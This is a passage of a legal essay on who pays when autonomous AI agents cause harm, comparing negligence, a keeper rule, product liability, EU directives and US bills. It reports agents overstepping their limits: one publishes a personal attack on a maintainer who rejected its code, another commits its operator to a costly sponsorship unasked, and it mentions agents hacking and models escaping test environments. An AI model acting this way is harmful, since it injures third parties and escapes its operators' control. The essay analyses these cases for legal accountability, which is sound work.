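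MJ Rathbun's operator had no such relationship with Shambaugh, and a bug-fixing agent was unlikely to injure anyone physically. Shambaugh could argue that the operator owed a duty to the maintainers of every project the agent worked on, since the agent was certain to deal with them. That argument is reasonable, but a court would have to recognise a new duty to accept it, and without a duty the operator's carelessness would not matter. Under a keeper rule, Shambaugh would only have to show at this stage that the operator was the agent's keeper.

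### What a careful operator would do

An operator can breach the duty while doing their best. In Vaughan v Menlove (1837), an English farmer built a haystack near a neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned. The farmer argued that he had used his best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent person. Negligence law therefore doesn't give novices the advantage that Lord Scott thought the Animals Act gave them. A beginner who deploys an agent that interacts with strangers must take as much care as anyone else.

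The most useful precaution against an attack like MJ Rathbun's is to require approval before the agent publishes anything about a named person. Yao would require agents to describe high-risk actions, including those that affect third parties or can't be undone, and get confirmation before taking them. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, already require approval for some technically risky steps, such as running commands. Yao wants the same check on legally risky steps, such as publishing factual claims. Permission given once, at set-up, offers little protection when the agent then runs for days.

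A careful operator would also limit what the agent's accounts can do. Yao reports that Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Blocking it from agreeing to payments might have prevented that. The equivalent for an agent like MJ Rathbun is an account that can submit code and save drafts of blog posts but cannot publish them.

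Reading the logs is a weaker precaution, because it usually happens after the harm, but it can prevent a second attack. An agent that sorts files may need only a monthly check, while one that posts in public probably needs a daily one. The least burdensome precaution is to stop the agent when somebody complains, since the operator loses a few hours of its work. MJ Rathbun's operator let the agent run for six days after the attack, and would find that harder to defend than anything they did beforehand.

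An operator may be negligent even if hardly anyone takes these precautions, because custom is evidence of what is reasonable but does not settle the question. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if their crews had heard the forecast on working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

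Ramakrishnan proposes making breach easier to prove against developers. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer had been careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. The inference is weaker against an operator, because a fault in the model may cause an attack that no operator could have expected. But a claimant hardly needs the inference if the operator let the agent publish posts that nobody had read, since that is itself evidence of carelessness.

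### The Hand formula and an approval step

Hand's best-known test of breach comes from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been looking after it was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless. Hand reasoned that a person should take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

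B < P × L

If the precaution would reduce the risk without removing it, the right-hand side is the reduction in expected harm.

Suppose an agent writes blog posts that name people, and one post in 1,000 contains an attack that does $20,000 of harm. (All the figures here are invented.) The expected harm is then $20 a post. An operator who reads each post before publication catches four attacks in five, and spends five minutes a post, worth $3. Reading a post therefore prevents $16 of expected harm for $3, so an operator who doesn't do it is negligent.

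The agent also sends thousands of routine messages, such as notes that a test has passed. If one in a million of these does the same harm, the expected harm is two cents a message, and spending $3 to read each one would be a waste. Herbosch points out that an operator could in theory prevent all damage by checking every output, but would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. The formula therefore supports requiring approval only for posts about people.

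This calculation's weakness is that nobody knows the probability of an attack. If one post in 10,000 contained an attack, approval would prevent only $1.60 of expected harm and would no longer be worth its $3 cost. Before an agent's first attack, a court would have little data for choosing between these figures. After a complaint, the choice is easier because the operator has reason to think the probability for this agent is high.

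### How much people use their agents

Even if the operator reads every post, one attack in five gets through, which leaves $4 of expected harm per post. A careful operator does not pay for that harm under negligence but does under strict liability. Under strict liability the operator would still read the posts, since spending $3 avoids $16 of liability, but would also have a reason to publish fewer posts. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that this is an advantage of strict liability, because it affects how much of a risky activity people undertake as well as how carefully they do it.

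Suppose half of the 200 posts are worth $10 each to the operator and the other half are worth $5. Under negligence, each post costs the operator only $3 in reading time, so the operator publishes all 200. Under strict liability, each costs $7, including $4 of expected liability, so the operator drops the 100 less valuable posts. Those posts cost $7 each in reading time and harm but were worth only $5, so dropping them saves $200 a year overall.

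A court could in theory find it negligent to publish posts of such low value, but courts seldom weigh an activity's benefit against its risk. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra driving endangers pedestrians for very little benefit, yet few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for it.

The result changes if other people benefit from the posts. If each post is also worth $3 to readers who pay nothing for it, each of the less valuable posts is worth $8 in total, which is more than it costs. Under strict liability the operator would still drop them. This problem is central to Ramakrishnan's qualified defence of negligence for the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which agents run. Most scholars of AI liability have preferred stricter rules, but Ramakrishnan thinks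 these would discourage developers from offering useful abilities, such as medical advice, whose benefits go largely to other people.

Shavell responds by proposing to combine strict liability with subsidies for useful activities. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because a developer would still have reason to block each use that might lead to a lawsuit. This reply is also convincing for operators, since governments will not subsidise individual uses such as writing a blog post.

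The keeper rule is a compromise between these positions. An operator who has no warning of trouble is liable only for negligence, and can publish the less valuable posts without paying for the remaining risk. Once the operator knows that the agent attacks people, they bear the full expected cost of every post. That seems a sensible point to increase liability, because the operator can then weigh the agent's usefulness against a known danger.

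Strict liability has less effect on operators who cannot pay. Suppose the operator of this agent has only $3,500 to lose. An unread post then carries an expected liability of $3.50. Under strict liability, reading the post saves the operator four fifths of that, or $2.80, which is less than the $3 of time it takes. Under negligence, reading the post removes the liability altogether and saves the full $3.50, so the operator has a reason to read it. Ramakrishnan makes this argument about catastrophes large enough to bankrupt a leading AI company, but it also applies to hobbyists, whom a single lawsuit can bankrupt.

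Herbosch also prefers negligence for operators, arguing that strict liability is too inflexible. On this view, the law should expect more care from an operator the more the developer has told them about the agent's limits, and in simple cases a fully informed operator might face something close to strict liability. This resembles scienter, since liability becomes stricter as the operator learns more. But Herbosch also argues that victims who cannot avoid the harm, such as a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car, need a strict rule that covers both the operator and the developer. These two views are difficult to reconcile, because a stranger whom an agent attacks is in much the same position as the cyclist.

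### When care cannot remove the risk

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Weil thinks it is inadequate. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that current science can neither predict nor prevent the behaviour that causes some failures, and that in these cases a court could not identify a precaution the defendant should have taken.

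Ramakrishnan replies that it can be careless to undertake an activity at all. In Bolton v Stone (1951), Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". The invented numbers show how this might apply to an agent. Suppose the operator learns, after several complaints, that one post in 100 contains an attack. Each post then has an expected harm of $40 even if the operator reads it first, and the best posts are worth only $7 after the cost of reading, so the reasonable precaution is to stop publishing.

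This is a good answer to Weil when the remaining risk is large, but when it is small the victim may get nothing, as happened in *Bolton*. A batsman hit a ball out of the ground, and it struck a woman standing in the road. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. An operator who reads every post and misses one attack would have a similar defence in negligence, but not under the keeper rule if they already knew of the agent's tendency.

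Ramakrishnan also argues that society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but not the release of an AI system that may behave dangerously in ways its developer cannot predict. In the lawsuits Ramakrishnan examined, developers said they had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The argument is weaker for operators, because as more people run agents for everyday tasks, courts are likely to treat running one more like driving, and will be reluctant to call it careless in itself.

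### Causation through a long chain of actions

The claimant must prove that the harm would not have happened if the operator had taken the missing precaution, so it matters which precaution the claimant chooses. A weekly check of the logs would not have stopped MJ Rathbun's attack, because it came too soon after the code request. An approval step would have stopped it, unless the operator would have approved the post. An operator who defended a negligence claim by saying they would have approved it would come close to admitting that they were happy to publish the attack.

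Causation is harder to prove against a developer. As Ramakrishnan explains, Weil argues that a claimant might show that the developer tested too little but not that more testing would have prevented the harm, because the model's workings are so opaque. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. The court held that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it.

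A claim against an operator will rarely need this help. The claimant has to show only that the operator let the attack reach the public without a check, and does not have to explain why the model wrote it.

The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind. An agent divides a broad goal into smaller ones, chooses tools, checks the results and changes its plan, so the operator may not have expected any of the steps that led to the harm. Yao divides the attack on Shambaugh into three stages: the operator's grant of authority, the agent's turn to a personal attack, and publication without review. Yao argues that if the operator had to foresee the specific mechanism, the test would become "a legal fiction applied retroactively".

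Herbosch answers that the defendant needs to foresee only the category of harm, partly because current AI systems perform specific tasks with obvious dangers. A self-driving car, for example, may crash. That does not describe a general-purpose agent well, and few people would have listed personal attacks among the dangers of fixing bugs. But MJ Rathbun's operator had also told it to blog often, which has the obvious danger of harming the people it writes about.

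A claimant in negligence does not have to show that the agent's tendency is abnormal, so describing the danger broadly does not weaken the claim the way it does under section 23 of the Restatement. Evidence that many unsupervised agents publish harmful things about people strengthens a negligence claim.

If a stranger hides instructions in a web page and the agent causes harm by following them, the operator will blame the stranger. Under the Restatement (Second), a third party's wrongful act does not protect a defendant whose conduct was negligent precisely because it created the risk of such an act. An operator who ignored a developer's warning about planted instructions would therefore have difficulty escaping liability by blaming the stranger.

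Yao compares an agent that abandons its task to an employee on a "frolic", the traditional term for leaving the job to do something personal. An employer is not vicariously liable for a frolic, and Yao would release the agent's user in the same way. An operator should still be open to a claim for their own carelessness, because their failure to supervise may have allowed the agent to abandon its task. Yao's analysis of the attack on Shambaugh is consistent with this, since the operator's liability there depends on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

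The agent's log is the best evidence of what happened at each stage, but the defendant may control it. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective logs against whoever was responsible for keeping them. This rule would help against hobbyists, who can delete an agent's entire history in seconds.

### Harm to feelings, finances and reputations

A claimant who proves carelessness and causation may still lose because of the kind of harm they suffered. Negligence law developed mainly to compensate physical injury and property damage, and Ramakrishnan's defence of it focuses on serious risks of physical injury. Agents that only send messages and publish text mostly cause other kinds of harm.

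Courts seldom allow recovery for purely financial loss. In Robins Dry Dock v. Flint (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the company chartering the boat could not recover for the time it lost. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's false accounts, and a lender who relied on them could not recover its loss in negligence. The court feared that one careless mistake could make the accountants liable to an unlimited number of people for unlimited sums. The same concern applies when an AI agent posts a mistaken claim about a company, since the post may reach thousands of investors.

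For emotional distress, American courts recognise a few exceptions. A claimant may recover if the defendant's carelessness put them in immediate physical danger or, in some states, if they saw it kill a close relative. Some relationships also create a duty, such as an undertaker's with the dead person's family. Otherwise courts can be strict, as in Gupta v. Asha Enterprises (2011), where the court held that a New Jersey restaurant that served meat to vegetarians had owed them no duty of care to avoid the resulting distress. A maintainer who receives forty hostile emails would struggle to fit any of these exceptions, however carelessly the operator ran the agent.

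Courts usually treat negligence claims over false statements about the claimant as defamation, because claimants could otherwise avoid defamation law's defences and perhaps its constitutional fault rules. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that some courts allow negligence claims for damage to reputation if the defendant caused it by something other than a communication. This exception might cover an agent that deleted a freelancer's finished work, so that clients thought the freelancer unreliable, but it would not cover MJ Rathbun's post, which was a communication.

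English law is a little more generous to claimants who have a suitable relationship with the defendant. In Spring v Guardian Assurance (1994), a company gave a former salesman such a bad reference that he could not get another job in the industry. He could not win in defamation without proving malice, but the House of Lords held that the company owed him a duty to take care in writing the reference. An employer that used an agent to write references would owe the same duty. A stranger whom an agent chooses to write about cannot rely on the decision.

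Negligence therefore has much the same gap as the keeper rule, so replacing one with the other would not compensate Shambaugh for distress or a damaged reputation.

### What a claimant must prove under each rule

The comparison below uses the Restatement's rule for domestic animals, adapted to agents.

| Issue | Negligence | Keeper rule |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant's position | The operator owed the claimant a duty of care. | The operator was the agent's keeper. |
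| The agent's character | The claimant need not prove anything about it. | The agent had a dangerous propensity that was abnormal for its category. |
| The operator's knowledge | A reasonable person would have foreseen this kind of harm. | The operator knew of the propensity or had reason to know of it. |
| The operator's conduct | The operator took less care than a reasonable person would have. | The claimant need not prove carelessness, and good precautions are no defence. |
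| Causation | The missing precaution would have prevented the harm. | The harm resulted from the known propensity. |
| Kind of harm | Physical harm, with narrow exceptions for other losses. | Physical harm, unless a statute adds other kinds. |

Negligence is usually the better claim for a first attack, because the operator may have had no warning about this particular agent. If the agent later attacks in the same way, the keeper rule lets the claimant avoid arguing about which precautions were reasonable and whether they would have worked.

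A claimant would do best to plead both negligence and the keeper rule, as victims of animals can in New York since *Flanders*. An operator who never read the logs or the complaints can deny knowing about the propensity, but that denial helps to prove negligence. An operator who claims to have watched the agent closely has a better defence to negligence, but will find it harder to deny having seen the earlier attacks.

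## Product liability and strict liability for developers

A claimant may sue the developer if they cannot find the agent's operator, or if they blame the model rather than its instructions. Product liability makes commercial manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. The claimant must prove a defect, but not what the developer knew about the particular agent.

### Three kinds of defect

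The American Law Institute's 1998 volume on products sorts defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer was careful. One example is the Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand and led to a 1944 California case. A product has a design defect if the whole product line is unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have made it safer.

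Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which the 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability adopts, the claimant must show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The risk-utility test resembles the Hand formula for negligence, so strict product liability for a bad design is less strict than its name suggests.

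California lets claimants use either test. In Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), its supreme court also held that once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), the court limited the consumer-expectations test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience.

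### The attack on Shambaugh as a defect

The manufacturing test fits MJ Rathbun's attack badly. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so the copy that attacked Shambaugh was no different from the others. Shambaugh could argue that the developer intended a model that doesn't harass people, so any harassment departs from the design. But that argument would make every mistake by a model a manufacturing defect, and courts are unlikely to accept it.

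A design claim is more promising. Developers expect operators to give their agents personalities, so a developer would struggle to argue that giving MJ Rathbun a mild personality file was an unforeseeable misuse. Under the consumer-expectations test, Shambaugh could argue that someone who writes "Don't stand down" expects a stubborn agent, not one that investigates strangers. But a court might find that jurors have too little experience of agents to apply this test. It would not matter that Shambaugh was a bystander, since American courts generally let bystanders sue over defective products.

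Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff would need to show that a safer alternative design was possible, which is unusually easy to investigate for software. An expert could give several models the same personality file and the same rejected code request thousands of times. Suppose one model publishes a personal attack in 40 of 10,000 runs and a rival does so in five. The rival is then good evidence that a safer design was possible, even if nobody can explain why either model behaves as it does. The developer could reply that the rival also refuses to write fair criticism, which would make it less useful.

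A claim under section 23 of the Restatement would fail if every agent shared the tendency at issue. A design claim can still succeed if a feasible change, such as holding posts about named people until the operator approves them, would have prevented the harm.

That change might belong in the agent software rather than the model. OpenClaw is free, and strict product liability covers only people in the business of selling or distributing products, so it may not cover OpenClaw's developer. The company that sold access to the model is a commercial supplier, but it could argue that it supplied a sound component to someone who built a dangerous agent. Shambaugh would also have to prove which company's model produced the attack, because the operator used several.

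A claim that the developer failed to warn the operator would probably not succeed, because the operator had told the agent not to ask and did not read its posts. A warning that agents sometimes attack people might have made no difference.

A larger problem for all these claims is that the 1998 volume covers harm to people and property, and financial loss resulting from that harm, but not damage to reputation.

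### Whether software is a product

American courts have traditionally treated a product as a tangible thing. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became gravely ill from eating mushrooms they had chosen using an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeal court held that the book's ideas were not a product, though it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one. In Rodgers v. Christie (2020), another appeal court held that an algorithm for assessing whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was not distributed commercially.

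The main case on chatbots is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI. She alleged that the app was defective because, among other things, it did not check users' ages properly and its characters claimed to be real people. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as one of several where courts have begun to treat AI systems as products.

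The ruling did not establish that the app was defective. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury heard her claim, and no appeal court reviewed the judge's distinction between design and expression.

The distinction between design and expression would help someone whom an agent attacks, but only up to a point. An agent's abilities to publish without approval and to search for personal information about a stranger are part of its design, but the accusation it publishes is expression. If Shambaugh sued over the missing approval step, the developer would answer that his whole loss came from what people read. That answer seems stronger than it would have been in *Garcia*, where the alleged harm was a death.

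### The European directives

Under European Union Directive 2024/2853, software is a product. The directive applies to products that a business places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain subject to the 1985 product liability directive that it replaces. Under the new directive's explanatory recitals, the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

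Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer that keeps control of the product, for example by sending updates, can also be liable for defects that appear later. This rule suits agents well because a provider can change a model overnight.

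The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose it, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if there was an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may exclude this defence. Developers will probably rely on it when a model behaves in a way nobody has seen before.

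Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property other than the product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The article does not cover harm to reputation, or to property and data used only for professional purposes. The recitals add that purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

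The maintainer who received forty hostile emails in a weekend could therefore have a claim against the provider under the European directive if she developed a diagnosable anxiety disorder, but not if she was only distressed. An operator who only uses an agent is generally not liable under the directive, although someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others can be.

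She would also have to deal with the recitals' statement that information is not a product. In the Krone case (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so was injured. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Unlike a newspaper, the agent chose the recipient and kept sending messages, which looks more like a malfunction than bad advice. No court has yet had to decide this under the new directive.

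In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people bring fault-based claims against operators. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Which harms are compensated would still have depended on national law, so the directive could have helped with claims for damage to reputation in countries where those claims require fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. European claimants must therefore rely on national law when they sue operators, although they have new help against manufacturers.

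### Abnormally dangerous activities

A claimant does not have to prove a defect if the activity itself is subject to strict liability. This rule comes from Rylands v Fletcher (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable for bringing something on to his land that was likely to do harm if it escaped. American courts later built the doctrine of ultrahazardous, or abnormally dangerous, activities on this idea.

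*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) lists the six factors in the Restatement (Second). A court considers how likely the activity is to cause harm, how serious that harm would be, and whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. It also considers whether the activity is common, whether it is unsuited to its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. The Restatement (Third) reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

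These conditions are similar to those that apply to wild animals. Keeping a tiger is risky even in a good cage, and few people do it. The common-use condition has the same role as domestication in the law of kept animals.

Henson argues that some uses of AI already pass the six-factor test. The article's example is a widely used tool for choosing which patients need extra care, which gave White patients priority over Black patients. Henson would still change the test for AI by dropping the factors about common use and location. Dropping common use would remove the most obvious objection, that AI is widely used, but it would also remove much of what separates dangerous activities from ordinary ones. Driving, for example, is dangerous, but it is governed by negligence rather than strict liability largely because nearly everyone drives.

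Henson draws a comparison with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of nuclear plants must buy insurance, and all of them contribute to a second layer of cover if the damage from one accident exceeds that insurance. After an extraordinary accident, victims need to prove only causation and damage. A few large AI developers could copy this system more easily than many hobbyists could.

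The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary by a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, makes two further arguments for strict liability. The first is that victims cannot prove carelessness or a defect when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories. That is a good reason to change the burden of proof, but European-style disclosure rules and presumptions might be enough without strict liability. The second is that the risk stays high "even with safeguards in place", which is the traditional ground for strict liability. The summary puts this argument under a heading about not trusting companies to take reasonable care, but negligence law already covers carelessness.

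The main argument against strict liability comes from Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid (1990), in which a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car in a Chicago suburb. Judge Richard Posner refused to make the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it, because ordinary care in maintaining the car could have prevented the leak. He based strict liability on whether the activity was dangerous despite care, rather than on whether the substance was dangerous.

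On that reasoning, the attack on Shambaugh did not result from an abnormally dangerous activity, because an approval step would probably have stopped it. The doctrine fits better where a developer tests a powerful model that can break out of its test environment in ways nobody anticipated, as Porcaro argued when proposing joint liability. Even there, Henson would limit the doctrine to injuries to people, land and personal property.

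### The American bills

Several proposals before Congress would change these rules. The most detailed is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee that day as its last action. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027.

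The bill lets a claimant sue a developer on four grounds: careless design, careless warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. Liability for a defective condition is strict. The bill defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that a surprising attack was not part of the design. The claim for careless design normally requires proof of an alternative design. A claimant who could not identify one might therefore try the strict claim instead, and a court would have to decide whether Congress meant to allow that.

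The bill treats operators, whom it calls deployers, much more leniently. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary from the sponsors, explains that a deployer is liable for substantially modifying a system or intentionally misusing it. Writing a personality file is neither if the developer expected people to write them, so MJ Rathbun's operator would probably not be liable as a deployer. But the operator might count as a developer, because that term includes anyone who "designs" a system for personal use, and a hobbyist who assembles an agent arguably does so. An operator is also liable in place of a developer that cannot "be made to answer for the harm", and a claimant who could not discover which model wrote the attack might rely on that.

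For harmful speech, the bill's most important feature is its definition of harm, which includes "financial or reputational injury" and emotional distress. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, covers only disasters that cause at least 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It declares the development and release of the most powerful models abnormally dangerous and makes their developers strictly liable. It exempts operators and users from liability under the Act, but not under other laws.

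The deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models, even if they come from separate events. Unrelated fatal accidents would therefore count as a catastrophe once there were a hundred of them, so the first victim's family might not know for nearly a year whether it had a claim.

The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), is closer to the AI LEAD Act but harder on operators. Developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly liable for a defective model to the extent that each helped cause the harm. A developer could not blame an operator's instructions, because the bill excludes "prompt engineering" from the alterations that shift responsibility. Courts would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, and could draw conclusions against a developer that failed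 to keep its logs for six years. The bill treats a model's outputs as part of the product. It doesn't define harm, so it would probably leave each state's usual limits in place. The phrase "severe psychological harm" appears only where the bill defines which models it covers and what developers should test for.

Hawley has also proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act with Senator Chris Murphy. Targeted News Service carried their announcement on 1 October 2026, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they have introduced the bill. The bill would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. It follows a series of break-ins, including the one at Hugging Face, where OpenAI was both developer and operator.

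The fullest description of a US senator's bill on AI agent liability is in a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would be liable if they knew the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking.

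The operator's half of this rule is the nearest thing in Congress to scienter, because it depends on what the operator knew about the agent. Asking whether software will act "recklessly" is odd, since the word describes a human state of mind. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports a simpler version from Hawley, in which users are liable for reckless deployment and companies for reckless design. The knowledge requirement would make little difference for developers, since any company with an advanced model knows that the model can hack. Disputes would be about the safeguards, much as in negligence. At the same hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to go further and make developers strictly liable.

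Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, on 7 October, according to her announcement on Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their agents. A discussion draft invites comments before a member introduces a bill, so the terms may change.

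| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what harm | On what standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in limited cases | Injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation, distress | Carelessness, a broken promise, or strict liability for a dangerous defect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Damage or loss from hacking | Operators: knowledge of the danger. Developers: inadequate safeguards and actual or expected knowledge of hacking ability |
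| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Harm by their agents to third parties | Open to change before introduction |
| Catastrophic harm model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Mass death or injury, disrupted infrastructure, very large property damage | Strict liability |
| Product liability model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers | Harm covered by the state's product law | A defect, judged partly by controls and testing |

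Of these, only the AI LEAD Act clearly covers damage to reputation and distress. It would make a considerable difference for harassment, because the maintainer could sue the developer over the first ten emails, which arrived before the operator knew of the harassment, if she proved that a reasonable alternative design would have stopped them. The bill's wording would make her claim harder. It covers distress "that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person", and it is unclear whether that phrase limits all distress or only the "distortion of a person's behavior" mentioned just before it.

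The constitutional rules on fault in defamation still apply, whatever the claim is called under the bill. A public figure could not avoid them by suing for emotional distress instead. In Hustler Magazine v. Falwell (1988), the Supreme Court rejected such a claim by a preacher over a magazine's cruel parody of him. According to its findings, the bill sets rules for products "without implicating expressive speech", which is hard to reconcile with compensation for harm to reputation.

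According to the copy of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) on Congress.wiki, the AI LEAD Act would also apply to harm done before it became law, and would give claimants four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. Shambaugh could therefore still use it if Congress revived and passed it soon. To recover for the details he says the agent invented, he would have to show that the developer's careless design caused them. He would probably recover nothing for the insults.

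Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) opposes the whole approach, arguing that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Other proposals differ on how much liability developers should bear. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, but not from fraud claims.

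### The breeder and the keeper

A dog's breeder chooses its parents and often raises it for its first weeks, but the keeper usually pays when it bites. Courts have disagreed about whether someone who sells an animal has sold a product. In Anderson v. Farmers Hybrid Companies (1980), an Illinois court held that diseased pigs were not products, because a living creature keeps changing after it leaves the seller. In Sease v. Taylor's Pets (1985), an Oregon court allowed a product claim over a pet skunk that had rabies.

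The Illinois court's reason suggests a sensible way to divide responsibility for agents. A model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so the developer should answer for tendencies that all copies share. The agent's instructions, memory, accounts and tools can change every day under the operator's control, so the operator should answer for how those changes affect its behaviour. The division is imperfect because a developer can replace the model at any time, which a breeder cannot do with a dog. The developer should remain responsible for the new model's tendencies.

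The two rules also depend on different evidence. An operator learns a good deal about an agent from a single attack, which makes the keeper rule more likely to apply. The same attack is weak evidence of a design defect, since even a well-designed model will sometimes fail. A hundred similar attacks by agents with different operators are strong evidence against the developer, but each operator may not have known about the other attacks.

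Warnings move some responsibility from developer to operator. Telling operators that a model sometimes attacks people who reject its work weakens any claim that the developer failed to warn them. It also gives operators who read the warning reason to know of the tendency. But under the 1998 volume, a warning doesn't excuse a design that the developer could reasonably have made safer. A developer that could reasonably have added an approval step cannot avoid liability by advising operators to be careful.

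Suppose an agent breaks into a stranger's home heating system and the pipes freeze and burst, and the agent's operator had no warning. The householder's best claim is against the developer, for a design that made the break-in more likely than it needed to be. If the operator learns of the damage but leaves the agent running, and it floods a second house, the second householder has a good claim against the operator under a keeper rule, without having to compare models or find a safer design. The developer may still be liable for the second flood, because an operator's foreseeable carelessness does not excuse a defective design. A court could hold both liable and leave them to dispute how to divide the damages.

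The AI LEAD Act would change this division less than its lenient treatment of operators suggests. Its rule for dismissing an operator from a lawsuit applies only to claims under the Act, and the Act lets states adopt stronger protections. A state could therefore create a keeper rule for operators while federal law covered developers.

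## Platform immunity: who is protected from suit

A victim who cannot find the operator or the developer will usually know which site hosted the attack. GitHub could have deleted MJ Rathbun's post at once, and its owner, Microsoft, could pay any judgment. But Section 230 protects American hosts from most liability for what other people post, and some of the other possible defendants may also be able to claim that protection.

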